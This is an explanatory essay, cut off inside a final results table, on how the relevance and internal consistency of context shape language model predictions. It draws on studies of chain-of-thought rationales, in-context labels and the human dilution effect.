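# Separating the effects of relevance and consistency on language model predictions with constructed inputs

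## What it means to vary relevance and consistency separately

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text that comes before it. Its answer to a question can therefore also depend on the text around the question, such as instructions, search results, solved examples and earlier turns of a conversation. This text is called the context. A context can change the answer because it is relevant to the question, because it is coherent, or merely because some text is there. To separate these causes, researchers use controlled input interventions, in which they change one property of the context, hold the others as constant as they can, and compare the model's predictions.

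A researcher can ask a model "Which continent is Greece on?" four times. The first time, the model gets the question alone. The second time, the question follows a short, relevant passage about Greece and its European neighbours. The third time, it follows a passage about how bees make honey. This passage is irrelevant to the question but cohesive, because its sentences belong together. The fourth time, the question follows words picked at random from a dictionary. These words are a random control, with neither relevance nor internal consistency.

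If the model does better after the passage about Greece than with no passage, the improvement could come from the passage's relevance, from its being well-formed prose, or from the presence of any text. The passage about honey tests whether well-formed prose is enough to help, and the dictionary words test whether any text is.

### Relevance, and what internal consistency is not

A context is relevant to a question if it bears on what the right answer is. In work on retrieval systems, which fetch documents and add them to the prompt, the usual test is whether the context contains the information needed to answer the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Llama See, Llama Do* that this test groups together contexts that are too different. If the question is which continent Greece is in, then "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and "Colorless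 green ideas sleep furiously" all fail the test, but we would not expect them to affect the answer in the same way.

"Greece is in Asia" is relevant because it bears directly on the question, but it is false, so it may not help. "Japan is in Asia" is harder to classify. It contains no information about Greece, but it hints that the answer should be a continent, and such hints can affect predictions a good deal. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations were words like "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia before the prompt, the model predicted "Spanish" instead.

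Internal consistency is how well the parts of the context fit together, regardless of the question. It covers cohesion, where the parts share a topic or vocabulary, and coherence, where the parts make sense together in the order given. Shuffling the sentences of the honey passage reduces its coherence but preserves its cohesion, because every sentence is still about bees. Correct grammar doesn't guarantee either property. For example, Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but its words don't make sense together.

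"Consistency" often refers to two other things. One is agreement between the context and what the model learned in training. A passage that puts Greece in Asia, calls Athens an Asian capital and lists the Greeks among the peoples of Asia is consistent with itself but contradicts nearly everything the model has read about Greece. The other is agreement among a model's own answers when someone asks the same thing repeatedly or in different words, which a model can fail at even without any context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), drawing on an earlier taxonomy, separates the corresponding kinds of conflict: between the context and what the model has learned, among pieces of the context, and within the model's own knowledge, which shows up as different answers to rephrased questions. Only conflict among pieces of the context is a failure of internal consistency, but a context can also fail without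 conflict, as a list of dictionary words does, because the words make no claims that could contradict each other.

### What the experimenter measures

The plainest outcome is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. It is also blunt. If a context drags the probability of "Europe" from 0.90 down to 0.55, "Europe" is still the model's top answer and accuracy does not move at all. So many experimenters record the probability of the right answer, or go one step further back to its logit, the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. The conversion is the softmax function. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

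*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, draw attention to a consequence of this: the probability of the right answer can fall while its logit stays put, because a rival's logit has risen. Suppose "Europe" and "Asia" are the only candidates, with logits of 5 and 3. "Europe" then has a probability of about 0.88. Raise "Asia" to 5 and "Europe" drops to 0.50, though nothing has happened to the support for "Europe" itself.

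Confidence is a separate outcome from the probability of the right answer, though the two are easily confused. It applies to whichever answer the model gives, right or wrong. Experimenters measure it either as the probability the model assigns to that answer or by prompting the model to state its confidence as a number. A context can raise confidence without changing accuracy.

### Three contrasts

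A contrast is the difference in a measured outcome between two input conditions. With the four contexts for the Greek question, three contrasts do the work. Suppose that the probability of "Europe" is 0.50 with no context, 0.82 after the relevant passage, 0.44 after the honey passage and 0.40 after the random words. (These figures are invented.)

| Contrast | What it isolates | Invented figures | Result |
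|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant minus irrelevant-cohesive | Relevance, with consistency held | 0.82 − 0.44 | +0.38 |
| Irrelevant-cohesive minus random | Consistency, without relevance | 0.44 − 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Random minus none | Generic effect of adding any text | 0.40 − 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Relevant minus none | All of these together | 0.82 − 0.50 | +0.32 |

Comparing only the first two conditions, no context and the relevant passage, would give 0.32 as the effect of relevance. This is too low because it also includes the 0.10 drop that any added text causes. Comparing only the honey passage with no context would show a drop of 0.06. This combines a larger drop with a small gain, so it could wrongly suggest that irrelevant text has little effect. The three contrasts must sum to 0.32 because the middle terms cancel, so the sum is not evidence that the three causes add up inside the model.

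Real contrasts need not have these signs. Kukreja and colleagues sort contexts into five classes. They illustrate the classes with a single prompt, "The capital of Germany is", and record how much each context shifts the logit of "Berlin".

| Their name | Context | In the terms used above | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Relevant, true | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Relevant, false | −2.6 |
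| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Same relation, another country | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | Irrelevant but coherent | −1.1 |
| Random | Calculator. | Random control | −0.2 |

Here the relevance contrast is 4.8 − (−1.1) = +5.9, and the generic effect is −0.2. The consistency contrast is −1.1 − (−0.2) = −0.9, which means that a sensible remark about computers lowers the score for "Berlin" more than a random word does. A longer irrelevant sentence, about computers performing mathematical simulations, has a shift of −2.3 and makes the consistency contrast −2.1. These results don't establish that coherence does harm, because they come from a single question and the random context is a single word, which can't be coherent or incoherent. The word is also shorter than the sentences, so length is a confound, a property that changed along with the intended one and could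 explain the result.

### The fourth cell

Relevance and internal consistency can each be present or absent, which makes four combinations. A design with relevant, irrelevant-cohesive and random text covers three of them. It omits scrambled relevant text, such as the passage about Greece with its words in random order. We can add that condition to the invented example and set the probability of "Europe" after it to 0.60.

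| | Consistent | Scrambled or random |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Irrelevant | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Consistency now adds 0.22 when the text is relevant (0.82 − 0.60) and 0.04 when it is not (0.44 − 0.40). The difference of 0.18 between these effects is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one property depends on whether the other is present. This makes sense for a question like this one, since good order helps a reader extract a fact only if the text contains it.

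The three conditions without the scrambled passage cannot reveal this interaction. If the scrambled passage had scored 0.78, consistency would have added 0.04 in both rows, with no interaction, and the other three scores would have been the same. The division of the gain between relevance and consistency also depends on which is added first. The relevant passage scores 0.42 higher than the random words. If consistency is added first, through the honey passage, it accounts for 0.04 of that gain and relevance for 0.38. If relevance is added first, through the scrambled passage, it accounts for 0.20 and consistency for 0.22. Neither order is the correct one, because 0.18 of the gain requires both properties at once.

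Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is more than three times as large as a rise from 0.90 to 0.93, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), at about 0.41 and 0.39. A probability that is already close to 1 has little room to rise. In the invented example, the interaction is still present in log-odds, where consistency adds 1.11 when the text is relevant and 0.16 when it is not.

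The fourth cell is hard to fill, which may be partly why so many designs leave it empty. Scrambling a passage is meant to remove its consistency and keep its relevance, but it can remove both, because relevance sometimes depends on word order. "Greece is in Europe, not Asia" and "Greece is in Asia, not Europe" make opposite claims with the same words. Scrambling also removes coherence but leaves most of the cohesion, because words from one passage about Greece still share a topic, unlike words taken from a dictionary. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should scramble the honey passage too, so that the two cells in each row differ by the same operation.

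Another worry is that the model may undo the scrambling. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) tested models on questions that came with two supporting facts, then randomly shuffled every word in both facts. Performance should have dropped sharply if the models were reasoning from what the facts meant, but it hardly changed. The words alone may have been enough to pick out the answer, or, as the paper acknowledges, the models may have restored the order internally before using the facts. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) gives the second explanation some support. It found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could recover sentences whose words had their letters jumbled, and could answer questions from such a context.

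It is possible to fill all four cells with careful writing and no scrambling. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used short Dutch stories from reading experiments, among them one in which Megan "again" eats an apple. The story is coherent if she ate an apple earlier and incoherent if she ate a pear. Separately, the story mentions a second fruit that she did not eat, and this distractor either matches the word "apple" or does not. Crossing the two gives four versions of each of 36 stories. The outcome was surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the critical word, here "apple". (High surprisal means that the model did not expect it.)

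In both the Dutch-only and the multilingual models, surprisal was lowest for coherent stories with a matching distractor, followed by coherent stories with a mismatch, incoherent stories with a match, and incoherent stories with a mismatch. So the earlier appearance of "apple" lowered surprisal at the incoherent ending, even though it came in a clause saying that Megan did not eat one. People reading the stories experienced a similar illusion. The study varied whether a word matched rather than relevance to a question, but its four conditions let Takmaz and colleagues measure the effect of the match separately in coherent and incoherent stories, which three conditions would not.

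### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists first studied this problem in people. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued that confidence in a prediction increases with the consistency of the evidence, even when consistency makes the evidence less useful. For example, people are more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for a student with an A and a C. This intuition is wrong in the standard statistical model of prediction, because expected accuracy does not depend on how much the student's scores vary.

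Two sources that tend to agree can predict less well together than two that are unrelated. Suppose that each of two tests correlates with later grades at *r*, and that the tests correlate with each other at *ρ*. The best prediction from both tests then accounts for a share 2*r*²/(1 + *ρ*) of the variation in grades. With *r* = 0.4, that share is 0.32 if the tests are unrelated and about 0.18 if they correlate at 0.8, since the second test mostly repeats the first. Kahneman and Tversky held relevance fixed by telling their subjects that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, and varied consistency by telling them that one pair of tests was highly correlated and the other pair was not. The subjects were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, across the whole range of predicted scores. Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of unfounded confidence the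 illusion of validity.

The same paper includes an early comparison of irrelevant text with no text. Subjects judged how likely it was that a man drawn from a group of 100 was an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. With no description of the man, they answered 70% or 30%, in line with the group's proportions. When they read a description of "Dick", a capable and well-liked man of 30, with no detail that pointed to either profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups, which suggests that they ignored the proportions. The comparison doesn't show whether the description had to be coherent to have this effect or whether any words would have done the same, because no subjects read a scrambled version.

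Later experiments made this a standard finding called the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information and makes people's judgments less extreme. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley demonstrated it in 1981 by asking people to predict the grades of students who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and adding facts such as the number of plants a student kept. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the grade prediction with unusual care in choosing the irrelevant facts. They used a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group rated it useless for the prediction, and further groups checked that the facts stayed useless in combination and did not suggest an average student.

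Subjects who saw only the study hours predicted a grade 0.575 points from the average of 3.0. Adding irrelevant facts cut that distance to 0.315. Among subjects who expected to explain themselves in a taped interview, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, apparently because they worked harder to find meaning in the useless facts. Confidence fell as well. Tetlock and Boettger also ran conditions in which the extra facts were relevant and either agreed with the study hours (a distance of 0.67) or contradicted them (0.175). Comparing these two conditions does not isolate the effect of consistency, because a hard-working student's boredom with most courses is a real reason to predict a lower grade.

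*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) also found the effect in judgments of moral character, across four studies with a total of 2,535 participants. The effect was more robust in judgments of bad people than of good ones. Its cause is less settled, and the same disputes apply to experiments on language models.

*A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the gap in five experiments, using a task with objectively correct answers. Participants judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence fairly accurately but overrated the relevant evidence on its own, perhaps because they filled in the missing piece themselves. A difference between two conditions can therefore come entirely from the baseline, and a question with no context is the same kind of baseline. Llama, for example, gave strange answers about the language of Argentina even without any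 context.

Another objection is that the irrelevant facts were never neutral. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that such facts change how well a person fits the type, so a fact typical of diligent students can strengthen a prediction even though it has no predictive value. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the effect partly to people's assumption that whatever someone tells them is meant to be relevant. The effect disappeared when the experiment cast doubt on that assumption. Rating each item as useless beforehand, as Tetlock and Boettger did, does not rule out either explanation.

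Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, tested people and language models in one design. They machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into four languages and back, which, with the originals, gave 250 sentences of varying awkwardness. People rated how natural each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw the sentences alone, another saw them after the three sentences that preceded them in the original article, and a third saw them after three sentences from a different article. This last context, which the paper calls random, is irrelevant but coherent, because it is continuous prose.

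Both the real and the unrelated context compressed the ratings, with bad sentences rated a little higher and good ones a little lower. Lau and colleagues attribute this to mental load, because if readers had been looking for a link between context and sentence, only the real context should have compressed the ratings. Ratings were also higher overall after the real context than after the unrelated one. Load cannot explain this difference, since both groups had a context to read first. Lau and colleagues call it a discourse coherence effect. It depends on how the context relates to the sentence being judged, so it is an effect of relevance in the sense used for the Greek question. The study had no scrambled context, so it doesn't show whether the compression requires coherent text or would occur with any text.

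Lau and colleagues turned the probability each model gave a sentence into an acceptability score and correlated the scores with the human ratings. Relevant context generally helped. The correlation with ratings of the sentences alone rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for a small recurrent network, and from 0.70 to 0.72 for the best version of BERT, a model that reads in both directions. Unrelated context lowered the correlation with ratings made in that same context, from 0.50 to 0.47 for the recurrent network and from 0.68 to 0.66 for BERT. Lau and colleagues mention one exception, a model called XLNet used bidirectionally, for which the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64. Their results also show a rise for GPT-2, from 0.35 to 0.41, on the score they favour for models that read left to right. They plausibly explain the XLNet result by noting that the model needs a long stretch of dummy text before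 a sentence to compute probabilities properly, and that more text of any kind seems to help it. This would be a benefit from context regardless of its content.

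## Worked examples in prompts, with relevance and order removed in turn

A demonstration is a solved example placed before the question in a prompt. A model does in-context learning when it learns a task from demonstrations without further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration also includes a rationale, the reasoning steps that lead to its answer, and the model then tends to write out its own steps.

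The word "relevance" can mean two things when applied to demonstrations. A demonstration's rationale can be relevant to the demonstration's own question, and the demonstration as a whole can be relevant to the test question, the one the model has to answer. Experimenters have varied both and called both "relevance".

### Taking a rationale apart

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested which properties of a rationale make it useful. They split each rationale into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are what the model must work through to reach the answer. In arithmetic these are numbers and equations, and in factual questions they are names of people or things. Language templates are the words around them. In "So in total they had 32 + 42 = 74", the equation is the bridging object and the rest is the template.

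Wang and colleagues say a component has relevance if it comes from the demonstration's own question, meaning it uses the same numbers or names, or is about the same subject. It has coherence if it is in the right order, so that no step depends on a later one. They removed relevance by swapping in random numbers (and changing the later sums to match) or by borrowing the wording of another problem's solution. They removed coherence by shuffling the numbers or the wording. They also wrote rationales by hand whose reasoning is invalid but stays on the subject and in order.

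One of their eight arithmetic demonstrations asks how many chocolates remain if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. Its rationale takes these forms, slightly abridged:

| Version | Rationale | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 remain. | 39 |
| Invalid reasoning | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Her sister therefore had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 remain. | 39 |
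| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. They ate 35, so 42 remain. | 39 |
| Numbers unrelated | Leah had 19 and her sister 31. Together they had 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 remain. | 21 |
| Wording out of order | They ate 32, so 42 remain. Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Wording unrelated | Patricia wants to donate 32 inches of hair and keep 42. Her hair is 35 inches long. It must reach 32 + 42 = 74, so it has to grow 74 − 35 = 39 more. | 39 |
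| Both out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74, so 32 remain. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. Together they had 42. | 39 |
| Both unrelated | Patricia wants to donate 19 inches of hair and keep 31. Her hair is 29 inches long. It must reach 19 + 31 = 50, so it has to grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. | 21 |

Wang and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, using 800 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and the 125 questions of Bamboogle, which ask for facts that take more than one step to find. They also tested its successor, text-davinci-003, and Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose training included chain-of-thought examples of both kinds of task. GSM8K scores are the percentage of correct answers, and Bamboogle scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

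| Version | GSM8K, davinci-002 | Bamboogle, davinci-002 | GSM8K, davinci-003 | GSM8K, Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale, answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Original | 48.5 | 45.2 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Numbers or names out of order | 35.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| Numbers or names unrelated | 27.5 | 34.0 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 32.1 | 41.9 | 63.9 |
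| Wording unrelated | 32.8 | 29.4 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Both unrelated | 11.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Invalid rationales work surprisingly well. On GSM8K, the model scores 15.4 with no rationale, 39.5 with invalid rationales and 48.5 with valid ones, so invalid rationales produce 73% of the gain that valid ones do. Wang and colleagues report that the model keeps over 80% of its performance, but that figure includes the 15.4 points it scores without any rationale. Even with invalid rationales in the prompt, the model's own steps were nearly always sound when it reached the right answer, and its mistakes were of the same kinds as with valid rationales.

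The model did copy the other faults. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its responses to the irrelevant demonstrations, and 15 were about other subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. After demonstrations with disordered wording, 14 of 20 responses were also disordered.

Removing relevance from the whole rationale lowers the GSM8K score more than removing order does (to 11.0, against 23.1). The same is true of the numbers alone. For the wording alone, removing order does more damage. The model scores 25.8 with a solution about Leah's chocolates in the wrong order and 32.8 with one about Patricia's hair. So neither relevance nor order always matters more, even within one model and one set of problems. The Bamboogle scores are too noisy to help, because with 125 questions the standard error of a score is about 4 points, and many of the gaps are no bigger than that.

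Two side effects complicate the comparison. The unrelated numbers lead to an answer of 21, so these demonstrations give the wrong answer to their question as well as an irrelevant rationale. Shuffling also makes the reasoning invalid, so the hand-written invalid rationales are a fairer baseline for the shuffled ones than the originals are. Against that baseline, shuffling the numbers lowers the GSM8K score by only 3.7 points, compared with 12.7 against the originals, while shuffling the wording still lowers it by 13.7.

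Wang and colleagues use "relevance" for the relation between a rationale and the question it answers. Both are part of the context, so this relevance is a form of internal consistency in the sense used for the Greek question. A rationale about Patricia's hair is no less relevant to a test problem about trains than one about Leah's chocolates. But when it follows the question about Leah's chocolates, the prompt no longer gives the model an example of a solution that sticks to its problem.

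A milder way to break the same link is to pair the rationales with the wrong questions. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) tried this with three demonstrations and found that it lowered performance less than adding irrelevant or inaccurate steps to the rationales. An earlier study by Aman Madaan and Amir Yazdanbakhsh found that using a rationale from a different example lowers performance significantly, so the size of this effect is unsettled.

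Order matters much less when the rationale is about the test question itself. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) fed model-generated rationales back as fixed context. Changing the order of the steps made little difference. Even with every word shuffled, accuracy was 69.6%, well above direct answering. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that three reasoning models could extract answers almost as well from chains with shuffled lines as from intact ones. With random tokens instead, accuracy was 13% or less.

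I think the difference likely arises because a rationale about the test question contains material for the answer, which is still there after shuffling, while a demonstration shows how to work through a problem, which depends partly on the order of the steps. Training results also suggest that order matters in demonstrations. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), models were trained on long reasoning chains, and shuffling, deleting or inserting steps did far more harm than errors within the steps.

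### Examples that the model writes for itself

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, varied the other kind of relevance, between the demonstration and the test question. They started from analogical prompting, which prompts a model to recall problems similar to the test problem, solve them, and then solve the test problem, all in one response. Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues, who invented the method, had found that it outperformed hand-written demonstrations. Qin and colleagues asked whether the similarity of the recalled problems contributed to this advantage. They changed the instruction as little as possible, so that the model instead wrote problems that were "n/a" (not applicable) to the test problem, random problems of the same type, random problems of other types, or problems about biology.

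Qin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, MATH (a set of harder competition problems) and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including reasoning about schedules, logical deduction and sorting words. To check that the model had followed its instructions, they measured the similarity between its examples and the test problem as the cosine between numerical representations of the two texts.

| Examples | Similarity (maths) | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
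|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.48 | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Not applicable | 0.24 | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type | 0.25 | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 0.13 | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples gave the highest scores on BIG-Bench Hard and the lowest on both sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the model did better after explaining photosynthesis than after solving similar problems. Two Llama models showed the same pattern on GSM8K. Llama-2-70b-Chat scored 45.1% with relevant examples and between 47.1% and 54.3% with the other kinds.

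One comparison in these figures bears on internal consistency, though Qin and colleagues did not design it for that. The biology examples and the examples "of other types" are both irrelevant, but the biology examples share a subject and the others presumably do not. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard are 5.3 points higher with the biology examples, but scores on the maths problems differ by only about a point. The two sets may also differ in difficulty and length, so this is at most weak evidence that consistency helps.

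One possible reason relevant examples hurt is that problems similar to a hard test problem are also hard, so the model may get them wrong. Qin and colleagues checked 50 of the MATH examples of each kind by hand and found that the model had correctly solved 62% of the relevant ones, 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random maths problems. Correctness was therefore a large confound.

To test it, they moved the examples from the model's responses into a new prompt as ordinary demonstrations. They could then replace the answers with either random numbers or answers from the stronger GPT-4, which were mostly right.

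| Answers in the examples | GSM8K: relevant | Not applicable | Random maths | MATH: relevant | Not applicable | Random maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's | 75.2 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 70.0 | 72.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the key factor is the accuracy of the examples rather than their relevance. On GSM8K this fits, since the three kinds of example are level once the answers are right. On MATH it doesn't. There, relevant examples go from last to first when the answers are corrected, 3.2 points ahead of the "not applicable" ones and 4.4 ahead of the random ones. The more natural reading is that relevance helps on MATH and that wrong answers had been hiding it. There is a sign of an interaction as well: moving from random numbers to GPT-4's answers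 adds 8.4 points when the examples are relevant, and 3.2 and 2.2 when they are not. (GSM8K shows no such pattern. And with 500 problems per run, gaps of 3 or 4 points are suggestive rather than firm. GPT-4 may also have explained its answers better, which would be a further confound.)

In the bottom row, replacing the model's own answers with random numbers lowered scores by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Wrong final answers, such as Leah's 21 chocolates in the earlier example, therefore probably account for little of the 21 points that text-davinci-002 lost on GSM8K when its demonstrations had unrelated numbers.

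The design lacks a condition with no examples. Qin and colleagues left it out because Yasunaga and colleagues had already compared their own method with it. The biology examples might therefore be helping, or they might just be harmless while bad maths examples do harm.

### The parts of a labelled example

Before either of these studies, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the parts of a simpler kind of demonstration, which has an input and a label but no rationale, e.g. a film review followed by "positive". They gave models 16 such pairs and then a new input, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The six models ranged from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Each model was run with two methods. The direct method scores how probable each label is given the input, and the channel method scores how probable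 the input is given each label.

They varied four things:

| Property | What they did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Drew each label at random from the right set | Falls by 0–5 points (on average 2.6 in classification, 1.7 in multiple choice) |
| Distribution of inputs | Replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus | Falls by 3–16 points in three of the four set-ups they examined |
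| Label set | Replaced the labels with random English words | Falls by 5–16 points in the direct method, 0–2 in the channel method |
| Format | Gave the inputs alone, or the labels alone | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

So it mattered little whether the labels were right. The demonstrations helped mostly by showing the kind of input text, the permitted answers, and the format in which an answer follows each input. The extreme case was MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from demonstrations. In classification by the direct method, it kept 95% of the benefit with random sentences as inputs and random labels, as long as they were paired. Min and colleagues infer that the model already associates positive reviews with the word "positive", and that the demonstrations only help it identify the task.

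They qualify this claim themselves. Their scores are averages over many datasets, and in the worst case, GPT-J on a set of financial news phrases, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points. They tested only tasks with a fixed choice of answers. They also expected that artificial tasks, which a model was not trained on, might depend more on correct labels.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured how much correct labels matter by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations. The slope of that line is the sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets it was 0.309, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, going from all correct to half correct would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues found. The slopes for single datasets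 ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest was for a hate speech dataset on which GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

A second measure compares this loss with what demonstrations contribute in the first place:

ground-truth label effect ratio = (*y*_correct − *y*_random) / (*y*_correct − *y*_none),

where each *y* is the model's score with correct labels, random labels or no demonstrations. At 0, random labels are as good as correct ones. At 1, the whole benefit depends on the labels being right. (The ratio is unstable when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is then close to zero.)

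Some of the disagreement is about method. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* mainly used the direct method and plain accuracy, and its slopes were smaller with the channel method. The datasets with a slope below 0.1 were mostly ones on which the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much on such datasets, so including them in an average makes labels look less important than they are. In datasets where one label is much more common, wrong labels also change the label proportions, which could make correct labels look more important than they are. With balanced demonstrations on five such datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J, but 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

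### Labels that agree with each other but not with the world

Random labels contradict the model's prior knowledge of, for example, film reviews, and they also contradict each other, since similar reviews get different labels. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) separated these two effects in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. In one condition they flipped every label, so positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". These demonstrations are consistent with each other but contradict prior knowledge. In another condition they used the labels "foo" and "bar", which are consistent and have no prior meaning for the task.

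Answers in the flipped condition were scored against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%, the level of guessing. Accuracy barely changed in small models but fell sharply in the largest ones. For text-davinci-002, it fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones very little.

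This largely reconciles the two sides. GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, counts as small in this sense. A large model could also be little affected by random labels yet follow flipped ones, because random labels contain no rule to follow. An experiment with only correct and random labels would miss this effect of internal consistency.

Training mattered as well as size. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with extra training on instructions, was better than PaLM at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. With flipped labels, its accuracy on the original labels never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The extra training seems to have improved the model's ability to learn from demonstrations, but increased its reliance on prior knowledge even more.

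*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory in which small models concentrate on the most important features of the data, while large models cover more features and so are both more responsive to demonstrations and more easily distracted by noise in them. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) still says it is unclear what models learn from the examples in a prompt.

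Prior knowledge also affects predictions when the labels are unaltered. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared language models with simple classifiers that learned only from the demonstrations. The two behaved alike when the demonstrations were highly relevant to the test input, but the language models did better with less relevant demonstrations, probably because they could use what they already knew. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, a classifier that copies the majority label of the ten nearest examples got 72% right, and GPT-4o-mini got 92% with the same ten. The study measured relevance but did not manipulate it, so datasets with less relevant examples may differ in other ways.

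### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Correct demonstrations might do harm, just as wrong ones can help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping each label or answer correct for the new input. For film reviews, they reversed the sentence's sentiment and updated the label. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" has the label "positive", and changing "can" to "can't" makes it "negative". For logic problems, they added distracting facts and reordered the premises. For maths problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. These changes to the logic and maths problems don't affect the answers.

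On SST-2, with 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% when none were edited and 56.9% when all were. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Most of the drop came after half of the demonstrations had been edited. Llama-2-7B still scored 94.7% with half edited at random positions, but 72.9% with 28 edited, so editing the last four lowered its score by another 16 points.

As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced the inputs with neutral facts like "The sun rises in the east", and the models' accuracy fell only mildly. The edited reviews lowered accuracy more, even though they are relevant to the task and correctly labelled. This agrees with what Min and colleagues found about format and labels, and it makes general disruption of the prompt a poor explanation. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that a model infers from the demonstrations what kind of input will follow. After several negated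 sentences, it may treat reversal as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews.

The experiments are less alike than the shared name for the edits ("task preserving") implies. The film reviews change in meaning and the logic problems do not. The logic edits also add irrelevant facts and disturb the order of the premises in the same step, so they can't tell us which of the two does the harm. The results on the hard logic problems, with eight demonstrations, were:

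| Model | No demonstrations | Unedited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
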